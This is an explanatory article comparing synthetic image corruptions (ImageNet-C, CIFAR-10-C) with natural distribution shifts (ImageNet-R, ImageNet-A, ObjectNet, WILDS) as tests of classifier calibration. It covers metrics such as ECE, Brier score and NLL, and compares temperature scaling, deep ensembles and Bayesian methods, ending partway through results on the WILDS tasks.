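# Synthetic image corruptions versus natural distribution shifts as tests of calibration

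## Calibration and the two kinds of changed test data

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class, such as "lighthouse" or "Persian cat", from a fixed list. It also gives its confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it assigns to the predicted class. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Suppose it makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8. It is calibrated at that level if 80 are right, overconfident if only 60 are right, and underconfident if 95 are right.

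Calibration matters most when someone acts on a model's confidence. A clinic may let software grade the retinal photographs on which its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor. This works only while high-confidence grades are rarely wrong, and that can change when the images change, for instance because the clinic buys a new camera. Researchers therefore measure calibration both on in-distribution data, meaning test images from the same source as the training images, and on images that differ in some way.

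Researchers can get changed test images in two ways. A synthetic corruption is a change, such as added noise or blur, that a fixed formula makes to a clean test image at a chosen strength. A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that comes from how, where or when people made or collected real images. Corruptions are easy to make and can be controlled precisely, and most of what researchers know about how calibration fails on changed data comes from them. To judge a classifier in use, researchers need to know whether those findings also hold for natural shifts.

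### How researchers measure calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration as follows: for every value p between 0 and 1, the predictions that a classifier makes at confidence p are correct with probability p. Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. The usual workaround is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

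ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of that bin's predictions that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

In a hypothetical set of 100 predictions, a classifier makes 60 at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

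An ECE of 0.08 could come from overconfidence or underconfidence. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports a signed ECE, which is the same sum without the absolute value. It equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, however the bins are drawn. In the example it is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08, and the minus sign indicates overconfidence. However, opposite errors cancel in the signed version. If 30 of the 40 predictions at confidence 0.6 had been right, that bin would have been underconfident by 0.15, the signed ECE would have been zero, and the ordinary ECE would have risen to 0.12. Seligmann and colleagues found that this rarely happens, because most of the models they tested were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions.

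ECE measures calibration only for the class that the network predicts, not how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. The estimate also depends on the binning, and its bias varies with the number of bins and the accuracy of the model. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

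Two other common measures need no bins. The Brier score sums the squared differences between an image's predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the true class, 0 for every other class), then averages these sums over all images. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Lower is better for both. In expectation, both are lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so both reflect calibration. Unlike ECE, they also reflect accuracy.

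As a result, a method can do better than another on one measure and worse on a different one. The three invented classifiers below each give the same confidence on every image, in a problem with two equally common classes.

| Classifier | Confidence | Share correct | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.9999 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

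Classifier A is equivalent to a coin toss, yet its ECE is perfect. Classifier C has the highest accuracy and the best Brier score, but it has the worst ECE and a worse NLL than B. The Brier score and NLL rank B and C differently because they penalize confident mistakes differently. The Brier score for one image cannot exceed 2, while NLL has no upper limit, and each of C's mistakes has an NLL of 9.2.

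The same split appears in real networks. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL got worse. Minderer and colleagues found that Brier score, NLL and classification error are closely correlated across models, so they also fitted a line that predicts each score from classification error and examined the residuals. Without a step like this, a method may get a better Brier score on changed images only because it classifies more of them correctly.

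### Two standard remedies

Temperature scaling is the simplest of the post-hoc calibrators, which correct a trained model's probabilities without changing the network's weights. A network computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, T, before softmax is applied. With scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes, the top class gets a probability of 0.87; with T = 2 the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.67. The order of the classes never changes, so neither does the predicted class or the accuracy. T is the value that minimises NLL on labelled images that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ECE on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, from 6.28% (0.0628) to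 1.99% for one network and from 5.48% to 1.86% for another. On CIFAR-100, it cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues state that they assume the training images, the images used to fit T and the test images come from the same distribution. A value of T fitted to clean photographs lowers confidence by the amount that clean photographs require, and the procedure does not adjust it when the images get harder.

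A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, typically five to ten according to Seligmann and colleagues. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method, which needs more computing but no extra data. Separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. For example, if five networks classify a picture as a cat or a dog, each at confidence 0.9, and three predict "cat" while two predict "dog", the ensemble's probability for "cat" is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58. If all five predicted "cat", it would be 0.9. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, so averaging helps when the members are overconfident but can make the ensemble underconfident when they are well calibrated.

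### Altered images and new images

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set consists of unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. The best-known corruption suite, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet's test photographs altered in 15 ways, each at five strengths.

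Altering existing images has several advantages. The images keep their original labels, since a blurred photo of a lighthouse still shows a lighthouse. Each altered image can be compared with its original, so any change in accuracy or confidence comes from the alteration and not from a different choice of images. Class frequencies stay the same. Researchers can also increase the strength of the alteration in steps to measure how calibration error grows.

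A natural-shift set lacks most of this control because people have to find or take new pictures, decide which to keep, and label them again, and each step can change the difficulty of the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed this most clearly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, where they tried to avoid any shift. They took new photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet had used, restricted them to a similar upload period, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Researchers dispute how much of the drop is due to the models. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, cite a later analysis in which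 the drop was 3.6 points after correcting for statistical biases in how the new set was built.

Researchers have already debated whether accuracy on synthetic corruptions predicts accuracy under natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and measured how much better each model did on changed images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. This advantage on corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with the advantage on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable result on other data. They gathered 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that performance on synthetic blur tracked performance on real blur. Training on artificially distorted images also cut one network's error on artistic renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. But on shopfront photographs, with training pictures from North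 America and test pictures from France, error roughly doubled and none of the methods they tried helped much. The answer seems to depend on how closely the natural shift resembles the synthetic corruptions. Neither study settles the question for calibration, which depends on changes in confidence as well as accuracy.

### The natural-shift sets

The sets in the table recur in the calibration literature. Several build on ImageNet, whose validation set has 50,000 images (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, 2024). *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which matches that validation set in categories and scale. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from practical applications in which the test data come from different places, times or laboratories than the training data. Shifts,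 a benchmark and competition series, covers several unrelated tasks, most of which are not image classification.

| Set | What changes | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, from a repeat of ImageNet's own procedure | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions in place of photographs | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a particular network got wrong | 7,500 | 200 |
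| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs | about 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint of everyday objects | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet |
| WILDS: iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new locations | over 100,000, training images included | 182 |
| WILDS: FMoW | Satellite images from other years | over 100,000, training images included | 62 |
| WILDS: RxRx1 | Microscope images of cells from new experimental batches | over 100,000, training images included | 1,139 |
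| WILDS: Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from another hospital | over 100,000, training images included | 2 |
| Shifts | Depends on the task: another city or weather for vehicle motion, another hospital for brain scans | depends on the task | depends on the task |

The number of classes affects calibration figures. ImageNet models output probabilities for 1,000 classes, but for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, researchers, including Minderer and colleagues, usually keep only the scores of the 200 relevant classes before computing any metrics. This changes the confidences, so ECE on ImageNet-R and ECE on the full 1,000-class ImageNet are not quite the same quantity.

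"Natural" test sets also include photographs selected because networks misclassify them. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from pictures on Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on each picture and discarded it if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter, and 80 remained after further automatic filtering and selection by hand. The researchers estimate that people still classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

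The network used to filter ImageNet-A has close to zero accuracy on it by construction, so its ECE there roughly equals its average confidence. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A large ECE on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflects how the researchers picked the images.

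ObjectNet's photographs are real, but they were staged rather than filtered. Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects with a mobile app, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes that the collection controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint, so the odd angles are deliberate. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that only 18,574 of the images fall in the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. The licence forbids using ObjectNet to tune the parameters of any model, which rules out fitting a temperature on it. Taori and colleagues mention possible problems with its labels, but a substantial drop in accuracy remains after accounting for them.

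### What it means for a conclusion to carry over

A verdict that a calibration method "works under shift" is not enough for someone who uses confidence to decide when a model should abstain. Suppose that referring an image to a human costs 1 unit and a wrong automatic answer costs 8. Accepting a prediction with probability p of being right costs 8 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 when p is above 0.875, so the user accepts predictions above that confidence and refers the rest. In the worked example above, the user accepts the 60 predictions at confidence 0.9. If that confidence were accurate, they would contain 6 errors and cost 48 units, compared with 60 for referring them all. They actually contain 12 errors and cost 96.

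Accuracy also matters to such a user. Minderer and colleagues compared two models of the same family, one with a classification error lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. The more accurate model was the better choice at every abstention rate up to 70%. But their calculation fixes the share of images that the model refers, so the confidence scores only need to rank wrong predictions below correct ones. A user who sets a fixed threshold, as in the example, needs the confidence values themselves to be right.

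For this user, a conclusion drawn from corruptions can carry over to natural shifts in three senses. The first is the trend, which carries over if calibration moves in the same direction on both kinds of test. Calibration error generally grows with the strength of the corruption, mostly because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. If natural shifts behave the same way, a threshold chosen on clean data will let through too many errors once the images change, and the user knows to raise it. If a natural shift instead left the model underconfident, raising the threshold would send people images that the model could have handled.

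The ranking carries over if the method that is better calibrated on corruptions is also better calibrated on natural shifts. Users need it to carry over when choosing between, say, an ensemble and temperature scaling, because they usually choose before they have labelled images from the place of use. The trend can carry over without the ranking, since every method may get worse on both kinds of test while their order differs between the two. If the order reverses, published comparisons on corrupted images would lead users to choose the wrong method.

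The size of the error carries over if the calibration gap on natural images is about as large as the gap on corrupted ones. A user who wants to correct for overconfidence needs to know how large the gap is. If predictions at confidence 0.9 are right 88% of the time on the new images, the user in the example should keep accepting them, but if they are right only 80% of the time, the user should refer them all. Size is also the hardest of the three to compare fairly, because the average error on a corruption suite depends on which strengths its designers included, and a natural shift has no strength setting to match against them.

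## The 2019 corruption benchmark and its conclusions

The usual test of calibration on corrupted images comes from two papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made the images and used them to measure accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, then used the same kind of images to measure how well seven methods stay calibrated. Tests on natural shifts can confirm or contradict their findings on the trend and size of the calibration error and the ranking of methods.

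### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are made

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote 15 functions that corrupt images and applied them to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Each function imitates a kind of degradation found in real photographs, and the functions fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
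| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera moving quickly towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting conditions, stretching of small regions, enlarging a low-resolution image, lossy file compression |

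Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five strengths, so ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the same corruptions to other datasets, including CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C consists of altered copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Gaussian noise is the easiest corruption to follow step by step. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted version of the original code, with all of its constants. A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel as a number from 0 to 255. The code divides that number by 255, adds random noise, cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, and multiplies by 255 again:

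new value = 255 × clip(old value / 255 + σ × z, 0, 1)

Here z is drawn from the standard normal distribution separately for each pixel and channel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The table gives σ and the constants for two other corruptions. The contrast corruption keeps only a fraction of each pixel's difference from the image's average. JPEG compression uses a quality setting, and lower settings give worse images.

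| Constant | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ, ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Noise level σ, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Contrast kept, ImageNet | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Contrast kept, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| JPEG quality, ImageNet | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG quality, CIFAR-10 | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

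A pixel with value 153 becomes 0.6 after division by 255. If the draw z is 1.2, the pixel's new value in an ImageNet photograph is about 177 at strength 1 and about 208 at strength 3. At strength 5 the sum is 1.056, which the code clips to 1, so the pixel becomes 255, the maximum. In a CIFAR-10 image, the same draw at strength 5 gives only about 184.

The designers set the five strength levels separately for each corruption and image size. The strongest noise on CIFAR-10 lies between strengths 1 and 2 on ImageNet, so an ECE averaged over all five strengths reflects different amounts of damage in the two datasets. This matters for estimating how large the error will be on real images.

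Some corruptions also vary from image to image at the same strength. For example, the code generates a new fog pattern for each image and adds frost by blending in a random crop from a photograph of ice. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the images with Gaussian noise also have slight JPEG artifacts.

The corrupted images keep the labels of the originals. The download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), provides a single label file that applies to every corruption at every strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". An unrecognisable image of a frog is still labelled a frog, and the most anyone can ask of a classifier on such an image is low confidence.

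Hendrycks and Dietterich measured classification error, not calibration. For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates over the five strengths and divided the sum by that of AlexNet, an older network, to adjust for some corruptions being harder than others. They found that newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images, but mostly because they made fewer errors on all images. Their rules for using the benchmark were that researchers should train on clean images, not on the 15 corruptions, and tune on four additional corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

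### What Ovadia and colleagues compared

Ovadia and colleagues asked whether a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy as images get worse. If it does, users can at least see that the classifier has become less reliable. They trained networks on clean images and compared seven ways of producing probabilities:

- A plain network, using its softmax probabilities as they are.
- Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on held-out clean images.
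- A deep ensemble of ten networks.
- Dropout. This method switches off a random part of the network during training and keeps doing so at test time. Ovadia and colleagues ran each image through the network 128 times, with different parts switched off, and averaged the probabilities.
- Stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight in the network instead of a single number. They again averaged 128 predictions, each with newly drawn weights.
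- Dropout in the last layer only, which is much cheaper.
- Variational inference in the last layer only.

Ovadia and colleagues used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They left full variational inference out of the ImageNet results because they could not get it to work well. On CIFAR-10, they tuned each method's settings automatically to get the best log-likelihood on held-out clean images.

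The benchmark used 16 corruption types at five strengths, which made 80 corrupted copies of each test set. This set differs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's standard 15 types, which make 75 copies. It includes Gaussian blur, for instance, which they had set aside for tuning. A list in the benchmark's code, published by Google Research, has 17 names, including all four tuning corruptions but not snow or motion blur. An average ECE from this study is therefore not directly comparable with one computed over the standard 15 types.

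### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Each method has 80 ECE values per dataset, one for each combination of corruption and strength. Ovadia and colleagues published the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of these values, which the table lists in that order. For the Brier score, the table gives only the median.

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Brier, ImageNet |
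|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.299 | 0.667 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.416 | 0.723 |
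| Variational inference | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | no result | 0.363 | no result |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.431 | 0.766 |

Quartiles combine all the corruption strengths, and Ovadia and colleagues showed the effect of strength only in box plots. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, later used their released predictions to report numbers by strength. On CIFAR-10, the plain network's average ECE was 0.046 on clean images and rose to 0.098, 0.139, 0.183, 0.236 and 0.315 at strengths 1 to 5. The mildest corruptions about doubled the error, and the strongest made it almost seven times as large.

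From results like these, Ovadia and colleagues concluded that both accuracy and calibration get steadily worse as the shift grows, whatever the method. Krishnan and Tickoo's figures support this with one exception. They computed the rank correlation between corruption strength and ECE, which is 1 if ECE rises at every step. On ImageNet it was 1.0 for every method from the 2019 comparison except the ensemble, for which it was 0.6. The ensemble was probably somewhat underconfident on clean images, so a mild corruption would lower its accuracy towards its confidence and reduce its ECE before stronger corruptions raised it. The ensemble's ECE was clearly higher for the strongest corruptions than for typical ones.

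Another conclusion was that good calibration on in-distribution data does not usually carry over to shifted data. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, the ensemble, dropout and variational inference all have an ECE between 0.02 and 0.03 at the lower quartile, which reflects the easier corruptions. At the upper quartile they range from 0.110 to 0.187. Someone who compared the four methods only on images close to the training data would have little reason to prefer one and no way to foresee the difference at the upper quartile.

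On ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the plain network's ECE by 46% at the lower quartile, 29% at the median and 21% at the upper quartile. Krishnan and Tickoo report that at strength 5 alone, it lowered the average ECE by only 18%, from 0.194 to 0.160. One would expect this shrinking benefit from a single temperature fitted to clean photographs. Dropout and ensembles average predictions that can disagree, so they can lower confidence more on some images than on others.

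In the study's tables, temperature scaling has a lower ECE and Brier score than the plain network at every quartile on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Snoek and Nado (2020), two of the researchers on the study, wrote in a blog post with the same title that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data", but the tables do not support this for images. Quartiles can hide individual corruptions on which temperature scaling did harm, but the only dataset in the tables where it was worse overall is one of online advertisements.

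Ensembles did best. On ImageNet their upper-quartile ECE (0.053) was lower than the plain network's lower-quartile ECE (0.057), so the ensemble was better calibrated on most of the hard corruptions than the plain network was on most of the easy ones. To check whether this was only because ten networks have more parameters than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, but calibration did not improve at medium or high corruption strengths. They also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that five gave most of the benefit.

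The size of the ensemble's advantage depends on how hard the images are. At corruption strength 5 on ImageNet, the ensemble's average ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.194 for the plain network and 0.153 for dropout. Even so, its confidence was off by about nine percentage points on average.

The ranking of methods below the ensemble depends on the dataset and the metric. Ovadia and colleagues wrote that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. This is true on CIFAR-10, where dropout even has a slightly lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile and the median. But on ImageNet, dropout has a better ECE than temperature scaling and a worse Brier score than both temperature scaling and the plain network. A user who needs both correct and calibrated predictions could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one who looks only at ECE.

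### Where the order of methods changed

The ranking of methods changed within the study itself. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits, but under large shifts it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. It was less confident overall and much less often wrong at high confidence. On CIFAR-10 it had a higher median ECE than temperature scaling, dropout and the ensemble, although at the upper quartile its Brier score (0.604) was second only to the ensemble's (0.572). Ovadia and colleagues warned that the order of methods on MNIST does not reflect the order on other datasets.

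The MNIST and CIFAR-10 shifts were both synthetic, so the ranking of the methods can change even between two kinds of synthetic shift. The two tests used different networks, images and types of alteration, and their effects cannot be separated in this study. Variational inference is also hard to train, which may be part of the reason. Krishnan and Tickoo got it to work on ImageNet by starting from the weights of a trained network. Its average ECE at strength 5 was 0.119, better than dropout and temperature scaling but worse than the ensemble.

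The methods ranked differently again on the advertising data, 37 million examples from the company Criteo. The task was to predict whether someone would click on an advertisement, and the researchers simulated a shift by replacing some of the input categories with random ones. Ensembles had the best median Brier score (0.366, against 0.385 for the plain network), but their median ECE was no better than the plain network's (0.100 against 0.097). Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085, and it also overtook the ensemble on Brier score when more than 60% of the categories were random. Even within the study, therefore, ensembles did best only on some measures and some data.

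Ovadia and colleagues did not test calibration on naturally shifted images. The unaltered data they used to test shift contained only classes that the classifier had never learned. They showed CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, and they tested a text classifier trained on ten newsgroups on posts from ten others. Every prediction on such data is wrong, so they could check whether confidence fell but not whether it matched accuracy.

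The one check they call a real-world problem has the same limitation. They trained networks to sort DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling, but even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of its predictions at confidence 0.9 or above. They reported no ECE because the unknown classes have no correct label. The result shows that ensembles can be better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but it is little evidence of whether an ensemble that knows all the classes stays calibrated when a hospital changes its scanner. Experiments with ensembles on the WILDS tasks test that more directly.

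### How the protocol spread

The test was easy to repeat. The code repository for *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* provides the trained models and their predictions on every corrupted test set, so a researcher can run a new method on the same images and compare it with the seven existing methods without retraining them. Standard software also includes the corruptions. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has a corrupted ImageNet with fixed randomness, so everyone generates the same images, and TorchUncertainty's *CIFAR10C* lets users choose a corruption strength from 1 to 5.

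Krishnan and Tickoo's paper is an example of a new method that relied on this test. They proposed a training loss that rewards a network for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. For each batch of training images, the method counts four kinds of prediction: accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), and inaccurate and uncertain (IU). A prediction counts as uncertain if its probability is spread over the classes by more than a threshold. The loss is then

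−log [(AC + IU) / (AC + AU + IC + IU)]

with smooth approximations in place of the counts, since a network cannot learn from a count that changes in jumps. The loss is zero when every accurate prediction is certain and every inaccurate one is uncertain.

Krishnan and Tickoo added this loss to variational inference and followed the 2019 procedure, with the same 16 corruption types and five strengths. At strength 5 on ImageNet, their method had an average ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.088 for the ensemble and 0.119 for variational inference without the new loss. They presented this as the best available calibration under distributional shift, and mentioned self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as applications. But all their shifted data were corruptions, except for house-number photographs used to test whether the network could recognise images as unfamiliar. They pointed out that it is hard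 to train on enough kinds of altered images to represent real conditions. Testing on altered images has the same problem, so their results don't show whether the method would still beat an ensemble on new photographs.

It is hard to judge from one example and a few software libraries how many later papers tested only on synthetic corruptions, but some researchers added other tests fairly early. Google Research moved development of the benchmark to *Uncertainty Baselines* (2021), a larger collection whose datasets include retinal photographs from a diabetic eye disease competition and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the same year, Minderer and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as well as on corrupted images.

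## Ensembles and Bayesian methods on the WILDS tasks

In the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, deep ensembles stayed better calibrated on corrupted images than the Bayesian methods tested. Seligmann and colleagues made a similar comparison on natural shifts, with newer methods and larger networks. They also ran the same methods on CIFAR-10-C, so their results can be used to check directly whether a ranking of methods on corrupted images holds on natural shifts.

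### What the methods do

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of a network's weights, although many other settings would fit the training images about as well. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many settings. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights chosen before training, and combine it with the training data to get the posterior, a distribution that favours weights which fit the data. As with the members of an ensemble, these settings should disagree on unfamiliar images. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so each method approximates it:

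- Monte Carlo dropout is the dropout method of the 2019 comparison. Each random choice of parts to switch off counts as one setting of the weights.
- SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves the weights repeatedly late in training, usually 30 times here. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the saved copies and draws new weights from it.
- The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. It measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move, and gives a wide distribution to weights that can move far without harm. Seligmann and colleagues applied it only to the last layer.
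- Variational inference was also in the 2019 comparison. The basic version, Bayes by Backprop (BBB), describes each weight by an average and a spread.

Methods such as dropout, Laplace and SWAG explore the weights around one solution, whereas a deep ensemble combines several solutions but uses only one setting of the weights from each. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also combined the two approaches, for example by building ensembles of dropout networks and of SWAG networks. Dropout and Laplace take about as long to train as a plain network, and SWAG takes up to 1.5 times as long. An ensemble of five takes five times as long to train as one of its members.

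### The six tasks

Three of the tasks are image classification. iWildCam and RxRx1 use a ResNet-50, and FMoW uses a DenseNet-121. Two are text classification with DistilBERT, a small transformer language model. In CivilComments the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and in Amazon it predicts the star rating of a product review. In PovertyMap, a ResNet-18 estimates the wealth of an area in Africa from satellite images. The researchers left Camelyon17 out of the main comparison because batch normalisation caused much of the accuracy loss there.

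On every task except PovertyMap, they fine-tuned networks already trained on other data. On these tasks they used variational inference only in the last layer, but on PovertyMap and CIFAR-10 they used it throughout the network.

PovertyMap is a regression task, so its calibration has to be measured differently. The true value should fall inside a well-calibrated model's 80% interval 80% of the time. Seligmann and colleagues subtracted the stated share from the observed share at ten confidence levels and averaged the results. As with signed ECE, a negative average means overconfidence.

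The table gives the signed errors on the shifted test data. The FMoW figures cover all regions of the world, and the CivilComments figures cover the group of comments on which each model was least accurate.

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments | Amazon | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −0.140 | −0.353 | −0.262 | −0.353 | −0.067 | −0.382 |
| Dropout | −0.138 | −0.349 | −0.288 | −0.417 | −0.019 | −0.316 |
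| SWAG | −0.117 | −0.327 | −0.301 | −0.184 | +0.031 | −0.386 |
| Laplace | −0.052 | −0.449 | −0.099 | −0.347 | −0.067 | −0.387 |
| Variational (BBB) | −0.093 | −0.293 | −0.045 | −0.361 | −0.154 | −0.333 |
| Ensemble, plain | −0.015 | −0.128 | −0.061 | −0.349 | −0.058 | −0.283 |
| Ensemble, dropout | −0.008 | −0.122 | −0.073 | −0.412 | −0.012 | −0.271 |
| Ensemble, SWAG | −0.033 | −0.124 | −0.078 | −0.183 | +0.040 | −0.280 |
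| Ensemble, Laplace | +0.046 | +0.020 | no result | −0.348 | −0.058 | −0.265 |
| Ensemble, BBB | −0.012 | −0.102 | no result | −0.338 | −0.105 | −0.309 |

For most tasks, the researchers trained one more network than an ensemble needed, then formed several ensembles by leaving out a different network each time. Any two of these ensembles share most of their members, so the reported 95% intervals probably understate how much ensembles vary.

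### Results on images

Ensembles helped on the three image classification tasks. On iWildCam, the plain network was right on 70.8% of the images from new cameras, with an average confidence of 84.8%. The ensemble was right on 75.2%, with an average confidence of 76.7%, which cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.0 percentage points to 1.5. On FMoW, the ensemble cut the gap by almost two thirds but was still overconfident by about 13 points. In the region where accuracy was lowest, the gap was 27 points.

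Averaging can also lower confidence too far. On iWildCam, a single Laplace network was overconfident by only 5 points, while an ensemble of Laplace networks was underconfident by almost as much. Seligmann and colleagues therefore conclude that ensembles are typically less confident but not automatically better calibrated.

Laplace is also the clearest case of a method whose rank depends on the task. It was the best-calibrated single model on iWildCam and the most overconfident on FMoW, where its accuracy fell to 37%, compared with 52% for the plain network. Drawing more random samples of the last layer's weights barely helped, but an ensemble of Laplace networks had the lowest ECE of all on FMoW (0.059). Its signed ECE is smaller (+0.020) because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The ensemble was no more accurate than the plain network.

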